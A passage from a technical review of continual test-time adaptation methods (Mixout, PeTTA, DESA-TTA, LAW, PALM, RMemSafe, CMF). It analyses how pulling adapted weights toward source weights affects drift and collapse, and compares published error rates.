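Curvature also matters for a method that resembles stochastic restoration. Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, fine-tuned language models while randomly swapping some of their weights for the pretrained ones. Each swap lasts for one training step, as in dropout, and Mixout rescales the remaining weights to compensate. For a current weight w and its pretrained value u, the network uses

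- u, with probability p;
- u + (w − u)/(1 − p), otherwise.

The average of these is exactly w, so unlike restoration, Mixout doesn't move the average weight. The pull comes from the spread around it. If the loss has upward curvature h, the spread raises the average loss by

(h/2) · p/(1 − p) · (w − u)²,

which is a quadratic penalty toward the pretrained weight. Lee and colleagues prove a general version for strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least some amount m in every direction. For these, the average loss is at least the original loss plus (m/2) · p/(1 − p) · ‖w − u‖².

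The theorem therefore doesn't carry over directly to stochastic restoration. Under a constant push, the loss is linear, so Mixout would not pull the weights back, while restoration would still hold the average drift at 99g. The theorem also doesn't cover entropy minimization in general. Entropy curves downward where a prediction is undecided, so Mixout's random swaps would push the weights away from their pretrained values there.

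Mixout stabilized fine-tuning more than a plain penalty did. Lee and colleagues trained BERT-large, a language model, 20 times on CoLA, a small dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The mean score was 57.9 with Mixout at p = 0.8 and 48.1 with the best of four penalties toward the pretrained weights. The best run with a penalty scored 65.6, slightly above the 63.8 of the best run at p = 0.8, so Mixout's higher mean came from fewer failed runs. At p = 0.7 only one run failed, compared with six for the weakest penalty. Random mixing can thus help beyond its average pull toward the pretrained weights, but Mixout's swaps were temporary and far more frequent than CoTTA's permanent resets.

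### When the push grows with the drift

Downward curvature is a problem for averaging too, because the push then grows as the weight moves away. Suppose the loss has curvature −c in some direction. Each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the existing drift by 1 + ηc, and averaging multiplies it by α. The drift shrinks only if

α(1 + ηc) < 1.

With α = 0.99 and η = 0.00025, this holds when c is below about 40. If c is larger, the drift keeps growing until the curvature changes, and with entropy that may not happen until the model is nearly certain of its answer. A fixed pull can bound the drift from a steady push, however long the stream, but it can't contain feedback stronger than the pull.

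## Should the pull grow stronger as the model drifts?

Strengthening a fixed pull would contain stronger feedback, but it would also limit learning on every mild shift. Some methods therefore measure how far the model has moved and pull harder as the distance grows.

### The trouble with one fixed setting

A deployed model has no labels for tuning the strength of the pull or CoTTA's restoration rate, and reusing values from another dataset is unreliable. Learning rates pose the same problem. Sójka and colleagues used true labels to tune each method's learning rate on a long ImageNet-C stream, then kept that rate for their other datasets. RoTTA did better than with its default rate, but CoTTA did worse.

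The best value also depends on the shift. In *DESA-TTA*, Belal, Hollard and colleagues (2026) adapted object detectors, which draw a labeled box around each object in an image. The best fixed teacher momentum was 0.9994 for fog and 0.9940 for clip art. A teacher takes about 1,155 steps at the fog setting, and about 115 at the clip-art setting, to close half the distance to a student whose weights stay fixed. No single value is good for a stream with both kinds of image.

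Hoang and colleagues add a theoretical argument that mistakes speed up drift, so a pull that is strong enough early in a stream may be too weak later.

### A model of collapse with two bell curves

Their argument comes from the toy classifier, which sorts numbers from two overlapping bell curves into negatives, centered on 0, and positives, centered on 2. Each class has a standard deviation of 1 and makes up half the data. The classifier labels ten new numbers at a time, then moves its estimate of each class's center toward the average of the numbers it just put in that class. The estimates follow the mean-teacher update with m = 0.95, so their update rate, 1 − m, is 0.05.

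Let ε be the share of numbers labeled negative that are really positive. The average of the numbers labeled negative is then (1 − ε) × 0 + ε × 2 = 2ε, so the negative center moves toward 2ε instead of staying at 0. Write D for the true distance between the two classes, d for the distance from the estimated negative center to the true positive one, and π for the true share of negatives. Hoang and colleagues prove that, on average,

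dₜ − dₜ₋₁ ≤ (1 − m) π [D − dₜ₋₁/(1 − εₜ)].

The right side is negative while ε exceeds the fraction of D that the center has covered. If ε stays at 0.1, the center stops at 0.2, a tenth of the way, and the classifier remains usable. Collapse requires ε to keep rising, which feedback can cause because a center closer to the positives attracts more of them. At ε = 0.5, the center ends up at 1 and the classifier labels everything negative.

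A higher error rate also makes the center move faster. From a correct start, its average step is (1 − m)πDε/(1 − ε), which is 0.0056 at ε = 0.1 and 0.033 at ε = 0.4, six times as large. For a given error rate, updating the teacher more slowly delays this movement but doesn't change where the center ends up.

The theorem supports slowing the teacher's updates more directly than a stronger penalty, since the toy classifier has no penalty. The theorem also assumes that class proportions stay fixed and that mistakes go in only one direction.

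### Measuring drift without labels

Nobody can compute ε without true labels, so PeTTA tracks how far the center of each class has moved. It uses the network's features, the numbers that go into the final layer. Before deployment, PeTTA records each feature's average μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀ for every class, using source images. During the stream, it keeps a running average μ̂ of the features of the images that the model assigns to each class. The drift of a class is

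γ = 1 − exp(−Σ (μ̂ − μ₀)²/σ₀²),

where the sum runs over the features. It is 0 when the averages match and approaches 1 as they separate. With a single feature, an average that has moved by 0.47 standard deviations gives a drift of 0.2, and one that has moved by 1.27 gives 0.8. PeTTA then takes the mean of γ over the classes predicted in the current batch.

The squared changes add up across features, so many small changes can produce as much drift as a large one. In a ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, a change of 0.03 standard deviations in each feature gives a drift of 0.84.

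A more serious problem is that the measure responds to the images as well as the weights. Fog changes the features even if every weight is still at θ₀, so a hard new shift can strengthen the pull before the model has adapted. Hoang and colleagues assume that adaptation will bring the features of shifted images back toward the source averages.

### One step at low and high drift

PeTTA uses the mean drift γ̄ to set both the penalty strength and the teacher's update rate:

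λₜ = γ̄λ₀ and 1 − mₜ = (1 − γ̄)(1 − m₀).

On ImageNet-C the base strength λ₀ is 10 and m₀ is 0.999. Suppose a student weight has moved 0.1 from its source value, the teacher's copy is still at the source value, and the penalty is the squared distance from θ₀.

| | Drift 0.2 | Drift 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty strength λ | 2 | 8 |
| Penalty's gradient on the student weight | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Teacher momentum m | 0.9992 | 0.9998 |
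| Teacher's movement toward the student | 0.00008 | 0.00002 |
| Steps to close half the distance to a still student | 866 | 3,465 |

At the higher drift, the student feels four times the pull and the teacher follows it at a quarter of the speed.

The penalty never exceeds λ₀, so PeTTA's pull is at most as strong as a fixed penalty of that size. It differs from the fixed penalty by letting the model move more freely while drift is low. The teacher's rule can slow or stop the teacher's drift but can't reverse it.

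### Tying the predictions to the source model

PeTTA also has an anchor loss, which compares predictions instead of weights. If s(c) is the source model's probability for class c on a test image, and p(c) is the student's, the anchor loss is

−Σ s(c) log p(c).

This is the usual cross-entropy with the source model's prediction as the target, and it is lowest when the two models agree. It takes an extra forward pass through the source model.

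The student also learns from the teacher's pseudo-labels q. With soft pseudo-labels and an ordinary cross-entropy for both, the combined loss is lowest at p = (q + s)/2. If the teacher gives "deer" a probability of 1 but the source model gives it only 0.1, the student's target is 0.55. An overconfident teacher therefore can't make the student equally confident unless the source model is too. The anchor loss has a fixed weight of 1 in PeTTA, whatever the drift.

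### Which parts prevent collapse

Hoang and colleagues tested combinations of these parts on their recurring streams. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over all 20 visits.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | DomainNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 43.5 | 46.5 | 45.3 | 82.0 |
| No anchor | 42.6 | 63.0 | 77.9 | 93.4 |
| Fixed penalty, 0.1λ₀ | 43.3 | 65.0 | 80.0 | 92.5 |
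| Fixed penalty, λ₀ | 42.0 | 64.6 | 66.6 | 92.9 |
| Anchor loss alone | 25.4 | 56.5 | 47.5 | 68.1 |
| Adaptive penalty | 27.1 | 55.0 | 59.7 | 92.7 |
| Adaptive penalty and teacher | 23.9 | 41.4 | 44.5 | 75.7 |
| Adaptive penalty, anchor loss | 26.2 | 36.3 | 43.2 | 62.0 |
| Everything | 22.8 | 35.1 | 42.9 | 60.5 |

On ImageNet-C, making the penalty adaptive barely changes the error by itself, while the anchor loss, whose strength is fixed, cuts it by 25 points, more than any other single part. On CIFAR-10-C, the adaptive penalty does far better than either fixed penalty. The timing of the pull seems to matter there, since the gain can't come from a stronger pull (λₜ never exceeds λ₀) and the weaker fixed penalty didn't help either.

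The averages hide when the model fails. On ImageNet-C, the error rates for individual visits were:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | 66.9 | 61.9 | 72.7 | 93.6 | 98.7 |
| Fixed penalty, λ₀ | 66.5 | 62.1 | 73.0 | 93.5 | 97.9 |
| Adaptive penalty | 65.9 | 62.1 | 76.3 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
| Adaptive penalty and teacher | 64.8 | 70.5 | 74.6 | 75.8 | 77.4 |
| Adaptive penalty, anchor loss | 64.8 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 66.6 |
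| Everything | 65.3 | 61.7 | 59.8 | 59.1 | 60.2 |

After two visits, a model with no anchor looks as good as the full method. By the fourth it has failed, and the penalties don't delay the failure. Slowing the teacher's updates stops the decline at around 77%, but the model doesn't recover. This fits the toy classifier, where the update rate affects only how fast the model drifts. Hoang and colleagues also found that whenever a model collapsed, the drift measure quickly reached its maximum, after which the adaptive penalty acted like a fixed one.

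### Anchoring weights or anchoring outputs

Distance between weights is a poor guide to changes in behavior. Suppose a tiny network's output is a × b × x, with both weights starting at 1. Changing them to 1.1 and 1/1.1 (about 0.909) leaves every output the same. Changing both to 1.1 moves the weights about as far but raises every output by 21%. A plain penalty on weight distance is almost the same for both changes, while the anchor loss penalizes only the second. Hoang and colleagues make a related argument that vector distances are not informative enough in a space with so many dimensions.

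The ablation is weaker evidence against anchoring weights in general. By default, PeTTA's penalty uses the cosine distance, which is small for modest movements. If the weights move at a right angle to θ₀ by a tenth of its length, the cosine distance is only about 0.005. Multiplying by 10 gives a penalty of 0.05, while cross-entropy on 1,000 classes can reach several units. The fixed penalties may have been too weak, and the test covered only two strengths. ROID, whose weight averaging has a fixed strength, kept its error near 62% on the same ImageNet-C stream, although its other parts may have helped.

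The anchor loss also acts only on images in the stream, so it doesn't directly protect predictions on clean images the model isn't seeing, whereas a weight penalty applies whatever the input. Used alone on CIFAR-100-C, the anchor loss (56.5% error) and the adaptive penalty (55.0%) both do worse than the source model, but together they reduce the error to 36.3%. I think this result better supports using both than replacing one with the other.

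### What PeTTA still needs

PeTTA needs feature statistics for every class. Hoang and colleagues computed them from unlabeled source images, using the source model's predictions as labels. When they used only a quarter of the images, the ImageNet-C error rose just from 60.5% to 61.4%, but that was still 12,500 images. As with EATA's importance values, whoever trained the network could release the statistics with it. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, that is about four million numbers.

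It also keeps a memory bank of 64 recent test images, balanced across the predicted classes, so that a run of similar images doesn't dominate the updates. The bank takes little space, but some applications may not allow storing test images.

The base strength, λ₀, still has to be chosen, but it doesn't need precise tuning on the three corruption benchmarks. Varying it from 1 to 100 changed the error by less than two points on each. Hoang and colleagues used 10 on those benchmarks and 1 on DomainNet, where they wanted to let the model adapt more freely.

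PeTTA also has no guarantee of stability. Its error hardly changed when the number of visits doubled to 40, but the PeTTA paper acknowledges that regularization can't rule out a gradual build-up of errors. The pull toward the source weights can also be too strong. In Lim and colleagues' tests on CCC-Easy, PeTTA was only three points more accurate than the source model.

### Letting weight averaging grow with drift

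DESA-TTA makes the pull in weight ensembling adaptive. After each gradient step, it moves the student's normalization weights a fraction a of the way back to θ₀, where

a = a_max δᵏ/(δᵏ + δ₀ᵏ).

Here δ is the student's average relative distance from its source weights, δ₀ is the distance at which the pull reaches half its maximum, and k controls how sharply it rises. If a_max is 0.02, δ₀ is 0.1 and k is 2, the pull is about 0.0008 at a distance of 0.02, 0.01 at 0.1, and 0.018 at 0.3. The model can therefore move almost freely at first. Unlike PeTTA's measure, δ depends only on the weights, so an unfamiliar image can't raise it directly.

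A pull that grows with drift helps contain feedback that a weak fixed pull couldn't, but only up to a_max. Beyond that, the pull is effectively fixed again.

Belal and colleagues also let the teacher's momentum vary. The allowed range shifts upward as the teacher drifts, much as in PeTTA. Within that range, momentum falls when many boxes have low confidence, so the student has more influence on an uncertain teacher. This matches their finding that the best teacher was faster for clip art, where the teacher was least certain, than for fog. The risk is that the student may be wrong too. The varying momentum beat the best fixed value on each of the three kinds of image they compared.

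On long streams, the detector kept its early gains only with the pull toward θ₀. This supports anchoring, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of a growing pull because the comparison was with no pull at all. Lim and colleagues compared fixed and varying strengths more directly, using a Fisher-weighted penalty toward weights accumulated during adaptation. Letting the penalty's strength follow the model's disagreement with the source model, instead of fixing it at 5, raised accuracy on CCC-Hard from 20.3% to 21.4% and made almost no difference on the easier levels.

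### Different strengths for different layers

Drift can also do more harm in one layer than in another. Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Layer-wise Auto-Weighting for Non-Stationary Test-Time Adaptation*, gave each layer its own learning rate. Their method, LAW, has four steps:

1. Take the model's predictions on the current batch as labels, and square the resulting gradients to estimate each layer's Fisher information.
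2. Add the estimate to a running total for that layer.
3. Take the square root of the total as the layer's score.
4. Rescale the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, raise them to a power τ, and multiply the learning rate by the result.

As *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* explains, LAW averages the estimates over a layer's parameters, so a layer doesn't score highly just for being large. If three layers score 1, 2 and 5, their learning rates at τ = 1 are 0, 0.25 and 1 times the base rate, so the lowest-scoring layer isn't updated.

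LAW lets weights with high Fisher information learn fastest, whereas EATA holds them most firmly. These choices are compatible because EATA measures importance on source-like images and LAW measures it on shifted images. LAW's scores also vary with the shift. They were highest in the early layers for blur and more even across the network for noise.

The power τ brings back the tuning problem. Park and colleagues reported these error rates, in percent:

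| | τ = 0.6 | τ = 0.8 | τ = 1.0 | τ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 39.6 | 17.7 | 15.7 | 16.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 30.9 | 32.2 | 32.8 | 33.3 |
| ImageNet-C | 77.3 | 63.4 | 60.1 | 61.7 |

The best setting for CIFAR-100-C is disastrous on the other two datasets, where it does much worse than plain renormalization.

In *PALM*, Maharana, Zhang and Guo (2024) object that LAW relies on noisy pseudo-labels and that its running total gives new batches less and less influence. After 100 similar batches, the next one changes the total by only 1%. PALM measures how far the model's softened predictions are from uniform and computes the gradient of that distance. It treats a small gradient in a layer as a sign of uncertainty, so it adapts only the layers with small gradients and freezes the rest.

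Within the chosen layers, PALM sets a learning rate for each weight. It estimates the weight's sensitivity S, roughly how much the distance from uniform would change if the weight were zero, and keeps a moving average S̄. The learning rate is the base rate times |S − S̄|/S̄, using the updated average. For example, suppose S̄ was 0.01, S is now 0.03, and the two count equally in the new average. Then S̄ becomes 0.02, and the weight learns at half the base rate.

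PALM raises a weight's learning rate when the weight's sensitivity changes, so it is closer to a detector of new shifts. Maharana and colleagues describe the method as giving larger updates to less sensitive weights, but halving both S and S̄ leaves their ratio unchanged, so a weight with steadily low sensitivity is barely updated.

The table compares these methods by error rate on the short streams, in percent.

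| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 20.7 | 60.9 | 62.6 |
| First block only, fixed rate | 18.6 | 32.0 | 65.5 |
| LAW, entropy loss only | 17.2 | 32.3 | 62.4 |
| LAW, Park and colleagues' results | 15.7 | 30.9 | 60.1 |
| LAW, Maharana and colleagues' rerun | 17.2 | 31.7 | 61.0 |
| PALM with pseudo-label gradients | 17.9 | 33.8 | 68.6 |
| PALM | 15.5 | 30.1 | 60.1 |

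Layer-wise rates prevent Tent's failure on CIFAR-100-C, even with Tent's own loss, but so does training only the first block of layers. Most of PALM's lead over LAW comes from comparing it with a rerun of LAW. Against LAW's original results, the lead is 0.2, 0.8 and 0 points. Replacing PALM's gradients with pseudo-label gradients hurts performance, especially on ImageNet-C. Freezing most of the network didn't prevent forgetting on ImageNet, where PALM's accuracy on clean images fell from 75.2% to 70.9% and LAW's fell to 71.6%.

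Other papers differ on how to choose the layers. *FoCTTA* (2025) adapts the five layers with the largest gradients, which tend to be early ones, and reports that choosing layers by two other measures of importance did worse than no adaptation. *ZOTTA* (2026), which adapts a vision transformer without computing gradients for its updates, compares each layer's features on 64 source images and 64 test images. It updates three layers whose features clearly separate the two sets, a sign that those layers are sensitive to the shift. It reports better accuracy and faster learning with these layers than with layers chosen by gradient size.

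On long streams, a lower learning rate is not enough to prevent drift. Lim and colleagues found that PALM's accuracy on CCC-Easy was 1.6%, compared with 33.9% for the source model. When they repeated four kinds of DomainNet image 20 times, PALM's accuracy fell from 13.9% on the first visit to 1.4% on the last. Small updates can still add up to a large change in a weight, and PALM has no way to pull the weight back.

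A layer-wise penalty would supply that missing pull. For supervised continual learning, *Layers Matter* (2026) points out that a layer that needs protection should have a low learning rate or a high penalty. It predicts that the best penalty for each layer follows that layer's sensitivity. In test-time adaptation, Lim and colleagues' selective resets come closest to this idea, since they pull hardest on the layers nearest the output.

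## What if the source model is a poor reference?

Pulling the weights toward θ₀ helps only if θ₀ is a good reference. On CCC-Hard, the unadapted ResNet-50 classifies about 1.3% of images correctly, yet most methods pull toward it as strongly there as on mild shifts. Some newer methods weaken the pull when the source model appears unreliable. Others update the anchor to include some of what the model has learned since deployment.

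### Weakening the pull when the source model is unsure

*Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) introduces RMemSafe, which builds on ROID, the weight-averaging method. For each batch, RMemSafe runs the source model and computes the entropy H of its predictions. With C classes, the gate is

R = 1 − H / log C.

R is 1 when the source model is certain and 0 when it gives every class the same probability. The gate multiplies a penalty on the distance from θ₀:

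λR(1 + 2h + D)‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here λ is 2, h is the adapting model's entropy on a scale from 0 to 1, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two models' predictions differ and ranges from 0 to about 0.69. The penalty therefore grows when the adapting model's predictions are uncertain or differ from the source model's, and shrinks when the source model's predictions are uncertain.

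R also controls a filter on the training losses. If the source model is certain and the two models disagree completely about an image, the filter halves the weight of that image's loss. This reduction shrinks as R falls.

When R = 0, the penalty and the filter both vanish, leaving ROID's usual losses and a small term that keeps the predicted class frequencies close to their recent average. None of these depends on θ₀. The RMemSafe paper calls this property graceful decay.

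CCC-Hard doesn't reach this limit. R averaged 0.26 on the one stream for which the paper traces the gate, about what a source model would get by spreading its probability evenly over 166 of the 1,000 classes. This lowers λ from 2 to 0.53, but the term in parentheses offsets part of the reduction. D was roughly 0.4 on that stream, so if h were 0.5, the overall strength would rise to about 1.2.

### Confident mistakes pass the gate

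Entropy measures confidence, not accuracy. With ten classes, a source model that gives one class 90% probability and splits the rest evenly has an R of 0.76, whether or not that class is correct. A model that gives the correct class 30% and splits the rest evenly has an R of only 0.07, even though its top prediction is correct.

The RMemSafe paper acknowledges this blind spot and tests it by shuffling the class labels on the source model's outputs, so a high score for one class becomes a high score for another. Shuffling leaves the entropy unchanged but makes nearly every source prediction wrong. If R were 0.8, the filter would cut most images' losses to about 60% and D would rise toward its maximum, so RMemSafe would learn more slowly and be pulled more strongly toward the source.

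The test compared RMemSafe with ROID, using Lim and colleagues' adaptive resets for both. On a ResNet-50, shuffling reduced RMemSafe's average lead from 1.05 points to 0.17. On a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), RMemSafe went from 0.48 points ahead to 1.14 points behind. The shuffled test had only three streams per level, so small differences mean little. It also left θ₀ intact, so it tests the effect of misleading predictions but not of misleading weights.

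### How much the gate contributes

With adaptive resets, RMemSafe had the lowest error in eight of the paper's nine tests. Without resets, it did worse than ROID in seven of the nine, including CCC-Hard on both networks. The advantage therefore depends on the resets, and the paper's ablation suggests that the gate contributes little to it. Each row of the table adds one part to those above it and gives the resulting accuracy, in percent, on CCC with a ResNet-50.

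| | CCC-Hard | Mean of three levels |
|---|---|---|
| ROID with adaptive resets | 15.44 | 38.73 |
| + gated penalty | 15.44 | 38.73 |
| + class-frequency term | 15.44 | 38.73 |
| + gated filter | 15.46 | 38.77 |
| + lower learning rate when unsure | 15.55 | 38.88 |
| + mirrored image at prediction | 16.19 | 39.77 |

The two gated parts add 0.04 points on average. Most of the gain comes from averaging the predictions for each image and its mirror image, which ROID could do just as easily.

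The paper replies that a closed gate should make the gated parts matter less. This is reasonable for CCC-Hard, but the penalty also adds almost nothing on the easier levels, where the gate is more open. The paper offers a similar explanation for why a 16-fold change in λ moved the error on CCC-Hard by at most 0.21 points. But multiplying every λ by 0.26 still leaves a 16-fold range, so the small change in error suggests that the penalty has little effect at any of these strengths, which may be because resets leave little drift for it to prevent.

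It is also unclear what RMemSafe replaces. The RMemSafe paper describes ROID's anchor as a fixed squared-distance penalty with λ = 2, but ROID averages the adapted weights with the source weights. The two are similar in strength. With ROID's learning rate and momentum, a constant gradient would move a weight to almost the same resting point under the penalty as under averaging at α = 0.99. However, the paper lists source averaging at 0.99 among the settings inherited from ROID, while its step-by-step algorithm omits it. If the code still averages, an ungated pull toward θ₀ remains even at R = 0, and graceful decay doesn't hold.

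The streams were also short, at less than 3% of CCC's usual 7.5 million images. The paper gives their length as 50,000 images, but its trace of the gate covers 3,128 batches of 64, or about 200,000 images. The larger figure seems more likely, because resetting ROID every 1,000 steps changed its results, and a stream of 50,000 images would end after 782 steps, before the first reset.

Adaptive resets raised ROID's accuracy on CCC-Hard by only 1.5 points in the RMemSafe tests, compared with 9.7 points in Lim and colleagues' tests. The RMemSafe paper attributes its lower scores to a roughly constant difference in the image files. But plain ROID scored slightly higher in the RMemSafe tests than in Lim and colleagues' tests (13.9% against 12.5%), so a constant difference can't explain the lower scores.

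### Damaging the source model on purpose

The RMemSafe paper tests the gate more directly by adding random noise to the weights of a CIFAR-10 network, then adapting the damaged network to 20 repetitions of the corrupted images. Both methods again use adaptive resets. The table gives error rates in percent for images presented in random order.

| Source accuracy on clean images | Average gate R | ROID | RMemSafe |
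|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.90 | 17.9 | 17.1 |
| 31% | 0.88 | 19.9 | 18.8 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 27.3 | 25.8 |

RMemSafe's lead grows from 0.8 to 1.5 points as the source model gets worse, as graceful decay predicts. But the gate barely weakens the pull toward θ₀. Even with the worst source model, which is at chance on ten classes, RMemSafe applies 82% of the ungated pull. The test also has no version of RMemSafe with the gate switched off, so mirrored images and the other ungated changes could explain the lead. The paper calculates that the pull causes 62% of the extra error ROID suffers from a damaged source, but only by assuming that the gate explains the whole difference between the two methods.

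When images of the same class arrived close together, R was lower, at 0.74 to 0.77. A completely frozen model would give the same predictions in any order, so the source copy probably recomputes its normalization statistics from each batch. If so, the model that the gate evaluates may be much better than its 10% clean accuracy suggests. Across all 18 RMemSafe runs, R correlated strongly with final accuracy (0.94) but only weakly with the source model's clean accuracy (0.35). R separates the two stream orders better than it separates good source models from bad ones.

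### Letting the reference move

Lee and Chang (2024), in *Continual Momentum Filtering on Parameter Space for Online Test-Time Adaptation*, argue that a frozen source model makes adaptation too rigid. Their method, CMF, averages the adapting weights with a reference ψ that changes during the stream. It borrows from the Kalman filter, a standard way to estimate a changing quantity from noisy measurements. Here the quantity is a good set of weights, and the adapting model supplies the measurements. Both ψ and the adapting weights start at θ₀, and each step has four parts:

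1. A gradient step changes the adapting weights to θ′.
2. The reference moves slightly toward the source weights: ψ ← αψ + (1 − α)θ₀.
3. The reference moves toward the adapting weights: ψ ← (1 − K)ψ + Kθ′.
4. The adapting weights move slightly toward the reference: θ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)ψ.

The Kalman gain K is P/(P + r), where P is the filter's uncertainty about the reference and r is the assumed noise in the adapting weights. After each step, P becomes α²(1 − K)P + q. Lee and Chang set q to 0.005, r to 1 − q and, for images, α to 0.99. If q is 0, K is also 0, the reference stays at θ₀, and CMF does the same averaging as ROID.

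At the default settings, K rises from 0.005 to about 0.06 within a few dozen steps and stays there. The reference then moves 6% of the way toward the adapting weights at every step and 1% of the way back to θ₀. If the adapting weights stayed fixed, the reference would settle 86% of the way from θ₀ to them, and the pull on them would be about a seventh as strong as ROID's.

The earlier equations for a steady push g and for downward curvature can include this second moving set of weights. For plain gradient descent at ROID's learning rate, they give:

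| | ROID | CMF |
|---|---|---|
| Drift under a steady push | 99g | 737g |
| Steps to halve the drift once the push stops | 69 | 572 |
| Strongest downward curvature it can contain | 40 | 5 |

CMF still limits the drift caused by a steady push, but the limit is more than seven times as far away. CMF is also much less able to contain feedback.

### Where a moving reference helps and where it fails

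The extra freedom helps on short streams. Lee and Chang compared the two methods using ViT-B/16 on a sequence of shifts. The table gives error rates in percent.

| | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-D109 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 45.0 | 45.0 | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| CMF | 44.8 | 43.4 | 42.7 | 57.0 |

The gains on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch fit the earlier finding that ROID's averaging costs some plasticity on single-shift datasets.

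Moving the reference helps less reliably when the training loss is unstable. With Tent's entropy loss on ImageNet-D109, moving the reference instead of fixing it at θ₀ raised CMF's error from 54.5% to 60.9%. With ROID's losses, moving it lowered the error from 45.0% to 43.4%. On ImageNet-C, moving the reference helped even with Tent's loss.

Lee and Chang also tested speech recognition, where CMF lowered the word error rate on volunteers' recordings from 33.4% to 29.6%. An earlier method, run continually, raised it to 120.9% (extra words can push the rate above 100%). But CMF's result is evidence for a strong, almost fixed anchor, because Lee and Chang set α to 0.8 for speech, and at that setting the reference would move only about 6% of the way from θ₀ to a model that stayed fixed.

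Lim and colleagues' results on full-length CCC streams show the danger. The table gives accuracy with a ResNet-50, in percent.

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| CMF | 49.3 | 40.6 | 0.9 |
| CMF with periodic full resets | 49.0 | 39.9 | 15.0 |

CMF matches ROID on Easy and Medium, but on Hard it does worse than the source model, probably because its reference moves with the adapting weights. Most pseudo-labels on CCC-Hard are wrong, so the errors they cause in the adapting weights carry over to the reference, and the pull back toward θ₀ weakens. The formula for K doesn't depend on the data, so the reference follows bad updates as quickly as good ones. *Bayesian Weight Enhancement with Steady-State Adaptation for Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Environments* (Lee) makes a related criticism, that existing methods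 neglect changes in uncertainty that reflect noise in the gradients. *Stationary Latent Weight Inference for Unreliable Observations from Online Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee and Chang) tries to identify unstable weights and backtrack them.

CMF can still work when the source model is poor. When Lim and colleagues repeated four severe ImageNet-C corruptions 20 times, the source model's accuracy was only 3.1%, but CMF's rose from 35.1% on the first visit to 39.4% on the last, while ROID's rose from 35.3% to 38.0%. CMF's moving reference did better there because the model kept learning something useful.

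### Pulling toward accumulated weights

Lim and colleagues' own method updates its anchor more cautiously. Between resets, it keeps a plain average of the adapting weights and of their Fisher values. At each reset, it blends these averages into a longer-term record, θ̄ and F̄, and starts the averages afresh. A plain average gives the latest weights no extra influence, which is useful because the weights just before a reset have adapted the most but are also the most likely to be corrupted. The penalty is then

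λ Σ F̄ᵢ(θᵢ − θ̄ᵢ)².

It helps the model recover useful knowledge that a reset has erased. Its strength, λ = λ₀φ², depends on φ, the share of images in the batch that the current and source models classify differently. If they disagree on 30% of the batch, λ is 9% of its maximum, λ₀. If they disagree on 90%, it is 81%.

RMemSafe's penalty also grows when the two models disagree, but it pulls toward θ₀. Lim and colleagues treat disagreement as a sign that the shift is severe and that knowledge gained from earlier shifts is worth keeping. Each interpretation can be wrong, since disagreement alone doesn't show which model is wrong.

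In Lim and colleagues' ablation on ROID, removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 51.2% to 51.0% on Easy, from 42.4% to 42.2% on Medium and from 21.4% to 20.2% on Hard. Nearly all of the benefit on Hard came from varying the penalty's strength, since a fixed penalty added only 0.1 points. They didn't report whether a better fixed strength would have done as well. The larger gains come from the resets, which still return weights to θ₀.

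A slowly moving anchor also worked best in a different setting, the reconstruction of moving scenes from images taken at different times and from different viewpoints. In *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2026), the network updates a small set of fast weights after each chunk of images, and an importance-weighted pull then moves them toward an anchor. With four chunks, the reconstructed views had a peak signal-to-noise ratio (higher is better) of 26.9 decibels without a pull and 28.3 with a fixed anchor. Replacing the anchor with the latest weights at every chunk gave only 27.0, while updating it as a moving average gave 29.9.

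An anchor that follows the model too closely therefore loses almost all of its benefit, as one would expect from the equations for CMF. But Ma and colleagues trained the whole network with these updates, and all four chunks showed the same scene. A classifier on CCC-Hard has to learn from its own wrong answers for far longer.

### Can a poor classifier have good weights?

On CCC-Hard, resetting CMF every 1,000 steps to a source model with 1.3% accuracy raised CMF's accuracy from 0.9% to 15.0%. This is strong evidence that a poor source model can still be a useful reference.

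Results on the damaged CIFAR-10 networks support the same conclusion. ROID started from a network that was at chance on clean images and repeatedly returned weights to it, yet still classified 73% of corrupted images correctly when they came in random order. The network had therefore kept some of what it had learned, even though the noise had ruined its predictions.

Anchoring to a poor source model can still work, partly because of normalization. During adaptation, a ResNet-50 recomputes its batch statistics, which alone makes it much more accurate on ImageNet-C than the source model. It therefore remains more accurate even if its weights return to the source weights.

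Normalization can't be the whole explanation, because resets also helped ViT-B/16, which has no stored batch statistics. In Lim and colleagues' tests on CCC-Hard, periodic full resets raised ROID's accuracy with this network from 14.3% to 25.7%.

The RMemSafe paper reports the opposite for the same network. On its short streams, adaptive resets lowered ROID's accuracy from 24.0% to 16.0%, which the paper attributes to returning to a degraded source model. Skipping resets whenever R was below 0.4 raised RMemSafe's accuracy from 16.8% to 23.6%. But resets helped the ResNet-50, even though its source model was much less accurate than the source ViT-B/16 (1.3% against 13.4%). The paper notes that source accuracy alone can't explain this. Error rates also ranged from about 58% to 100% across streams, so the harm from resets may not be reliable. Over a full-length stream, the model has more time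 to collapse and more to gain from a reset.

It therefore matters whether a method anchors the weights or the predictions. Copying the source model's predictions on the current images, as PeTTA's anchor loss does, is risky when nearly all those predictions are wrong. Pulling the adapted model toward the source weights can still preserve useful features. RMemSafe uses the entropy of the source model's predictions to set how much it relies on both the predictions and the weights, which makes more sense for its filter than for its penalty.

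### Asking the source model about familiar images

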